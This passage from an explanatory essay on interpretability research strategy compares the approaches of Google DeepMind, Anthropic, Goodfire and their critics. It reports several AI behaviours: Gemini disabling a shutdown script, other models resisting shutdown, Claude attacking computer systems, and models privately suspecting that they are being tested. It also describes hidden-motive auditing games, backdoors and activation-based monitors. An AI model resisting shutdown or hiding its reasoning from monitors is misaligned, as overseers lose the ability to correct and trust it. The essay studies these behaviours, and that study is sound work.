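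Even when the parts are readable, the connections between them can mislead. Parts in different layers pass information through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep their directions from overlapping. Suppose a feature for French cookery writes along the direction (1, 0), and a later feature for tax law reads along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these directions gives a connection of 0.6, so someone reading the weights would conclude that cookery strongly activates tax law. But the connection has no effect if the two subjects never appear together.

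Turner and colleagues call a connection like this an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, their team found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They hope to identify and remove interference weights, which would leave a sparser network that people could read. So far they have studied these weights in a one-layer transformer. Neurons in different layers are also connected through the residual stream, so Goodfire's neurons probably have the same problem.

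Ruling out a backdoor would also require knowing what every neuron does in rare cases. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that usually relates to Colorado but occasionally plays a role involving tornadoes. A description based on ordinary text could easily miss such a role, and a secret trigger would be even rarer. Until descriptions cover such cases, the readable neurons give more reason to expect useful partial explanations than guarantees.

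### Help with a chosen task

Google DeepMind's team once aimed for complete reverse engineering, but says its goals led it to change its mind. Its priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to turn out well. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful within two to five. It also believes that researchers easily fool themselves unless they regularly test their ideas on something objective.

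The team's remedy is to pair each project's larger aim, its "North Star", with a proxy task. The North Star is usually something nobody can test yet, such as finding hidden goals in future AI systems. Researchers can measure success at the proxy task now, and that success should make them more confident of reaching the larger aim. For hidden goals, they could train a model to have a chosen goal and see whether colleagues who haven't been told what it is can discover it.

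Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test. Researchers had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, uncovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without them, the auditor succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the training data. Google DeepMind had criticised an earlier auditing game because the players had that data, and some of them in effect just searched it for suspicious documents. The descriptions helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, which an account of one successful audit would not have shown.

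Google DeepMind's team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, a rule it calls method minimalism. Its example is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script instead. To find out why, the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't finish the problems and also allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Nobody had to locate a concept of self-preservation. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.)

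The team's experience with sparse autoencoders pushed it in the same direction. In 2024 it worked on making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but it couldn't tell what a given improvement would make possible. It learned more by trying them on tasks. Probes built on autoencoder features mostly did no better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has any information about the person or thing under discussion.

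A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the most important discoveries have uses nobody can foresee. The commenter's example was Newton, who could not have planned around the benefits of mechanics before he had the theory, and would have done worse if he had considered only projects likely to produce benefits within ten years. The team accepts that this might be true and says its members disagree about how much weight to give it. It still thinks too many people already choose basic science because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to join the field should probably do something more practical.

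That answers how many people should do basic science, but the team's leading example supports the critic. The steering experiments that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Google DeepMind reports this and adds that making the rate of misbehaviour a target would have been a mistake. A team trying to raise that rate would choose vectors that caused misbehaviour, whether or not those vectors did so by suppressing the model's belief that it was being tested.

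The team recommends making room for curiosity by exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then finding a proxy task to check the findings. This lets researchers choose the task after seeing their results, which brings back some of the risk of self-deception, because someone who tries enough tasks will eventually succeed at one by luck. If each of 20 independent tasks has a one-in-twenty chance of a lucky success, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent.

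*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers who explore before choosing a proxy task can also be misled by chance, so they should repeat the test on a new model or dataset.

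### Judging research by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that people use it to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They assume that understanding a model should eventually help someone improve it or use it more safely, and that researchers currently have little incentive to show this. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

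They rate research on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, ranging from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for changing a model. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful, ranging from an untested suggestion to an action with measured benefits outside interpretability.

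Orgad and colleagues rate ROME, the method for rewriting facts, highly on both. This seems right for the method as a whole, which gives an exact formula for changing a matrix and did well in tests. But causal tracing, the localisation result behind it, suggests two actions. One is to edit MLPs at the last token of the subject, and later experiments supported this choice. The other, equally concrete, is to trace each fact separately and edit it in the layer that tracing picks out. Hase and colleagues tested this and found almost no benefit.

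The scale has no obvious place for an action that researchers tested and found useless, because its low end is for untested ideas. But a negative result can also change decisions. Most researchers who use these editing methods now choose a layer once for each model, and Hase and colleagues' result gives them a good reason not to trace every fact.

One objection is that the standard would discourage basic research. Orgad and colleagues answer that they don't expect every study to have an immediate use and consider exploratory work essential. In 2021, for example, Geva and colleagues proposed that MLPs work like key-value memories. They recommended no particular action, but ROME later relied on the idea. The example answers the objection, but it also shows that a rating can be badly wrong about a paper's eventual value. The ratings therefore make more sense for a line of research that has had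 several years to produce something useful.

Another objection is that journals and conferences should reward new ideas, and applications are mere engineering. Orgad and colleagues reply that an application is also a stricter test of an idea, because an explanation that comes from a quirk of the analysis is less likely to work in practice. This is true only up to a point, because Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful by editing random attention heads. A successful edit therefore can't show that researchers have explained truthfulness correctly. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to show that their methods beat prompting and fine-tuning. Doing so would show that a method is useful, but the explanation would still need separate evidence.

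A useful method may still be unavailable to the people who need it, because most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights and activations, which companies usually keep private for their most powerful models. An outside researcher may therefore make a precise, well-tested recommendation that only the developer can carry out.

### Whether networks are too complex

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) disputes that people can understand a large network by studying its parts. It compares networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following molecules. The essay also argues that an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, while the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could replace those weights, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation would also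 leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Finally, the essay argues that interpretability has produced almost nothing despite years of investment.

The argument about length is weaker than it looks, because nobody has to explain a whole network at once. About 200 neurons were enough to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Describing all of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons in 100 characters each would take about 46 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the weights. People could search these descriptions instead of reading them all, as programmers do with large programs.

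The catalogue would leave out a lot, though, so the point about unusual cases still matters. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent, which is also where descriptions work best. The 2.9 per cent loss from switching off weak activations is an average, so there could still be serious errors on rare inputs. If all the damage fell on one token in a hundred, the error on those tokens would almost quadruple. Google DeepMind's team similarly thinks that networks have some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with many messy rules that researchers have barely begun to understand.

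The AI Frontiers essay's claim that interpretability brings almost no returns is now out of date. Since the essay appeared in May 2025, Google has deployed activation probes on Gemini, and Anthropic has steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see how it behaves when it is less aware of being tested. Both uses fit the approach the essay recommends, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. The essay's view of which methods would be useful has therefore held up better than its claim about returns.

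Researchers have also had some success with single neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that restoring a few dozen neurons could bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten. But in a 2023 study cited by AI Frontiers, researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found only a partial explanation. AI agents can now describe neurons in bulk, which reduces the labour but doesn't make the explanations complete.

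Representation engineering has also had failures. The unlearning method RMU hid much of the dangerous knowledge it was meant to remove, though the essay, whose author has worked on representation engineering, lists unlearning such knowledge among the field's successes. In AxBench, steering models with vectors made from average activations worked much less well than prompting them.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from tests on randomised networks. AI Frontiers cites a 2020 paper on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. The maps barely changed when researchers gave some of the model's layers random values. Méloux and colleagues report that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

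This is a strong reason to distrust an explanation that nobody has compared with one for a random network, but some findings have held up in that comparison. In Othello-GPT, probes recovered the board state far more accurately after training than when the weights were random. Méloux and colleagues want to make such comparisons routine by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and specific alternatives to test it against. They also warn that several explanations may fit the same data equally well, and then more of the same data won't show which is right.

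### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was for years a leading advocate of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that over the previous year the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that goes unmentioned in models' text, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

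Researchers locate concepts partly because developers need to understand why models behave as they do. The team has worked hard to investigate incidents in which Claude misbehaved, such as its attacks on real computer systems. Developers also need to catch such behaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. Lindsey is also concerned that models' written reasoning will become less useful for these tasks.

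The team's results also influenced the decision. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough that Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on it. Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but it no longer tries to explain everything in terms of a network's smallest parts. Its decision is evidence about what is most useful to a company with urgent problems, but only weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. That same autumn, Goodfire's researchers became more optimistic about understanding networks neuron by neuron.

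### Facts, time horizons and aims

The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether models' reasoning will remain visible in their text. Google DeepMind's shutdown study worked because Gemini wrote down what confused it. In an Anthropic test that gave Claude the chance to take destructive actions while writing code, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's activations nonetheless showed signs of this suspicion 16 per cent of the time. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

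If the descriptions are right, someone reading only the text would have missed the suspicion in all of those cases. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that the method doesn't flag suspicion of a test indiscriminately, but the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details. Researchers could learn more by giving models information in training that the models don't reveal, then comparing monitors that read text with monitors that read activations. If the text monitors did worse, reading activations would be the better choice under Google DeepMind's own rule, because the simplest method would have failed. The team already considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that might one day reason in vectors instead of words, but it has put off studying this because nobody knows what such models will look like.

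Researchers also disagree about how much of a network's behaviour is explained by the parts they can interpret. They could partly settle this by using descriptions of neurons to predict what a model will do on rare inputs, then checking the predictions.

People who agreed on all the facts would still differ over time horizons. If a full account of a large model took eight years, it would come too late to help with dangerous systems that arrive in three years, but it could be very valuable if they arrive in fifteen. According to AI Frontiers, Amodei hoped in April 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help within 18 months.

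Google DeepMind's team says it would want regular tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research goes faster with feedback. The team supports the claim about feedback mainly with its own experience.

People also want different things from the research. Google DeepMind's team accepts that a scientist who only wants to understand networks has less need for a guiding goal, though it would still expect the scientist to test predictions. Such a scientist would consider finding the board inside Othello-GPT worthwhile in itself, while Orgad and colleagues would judge the finding by what people could do with it.
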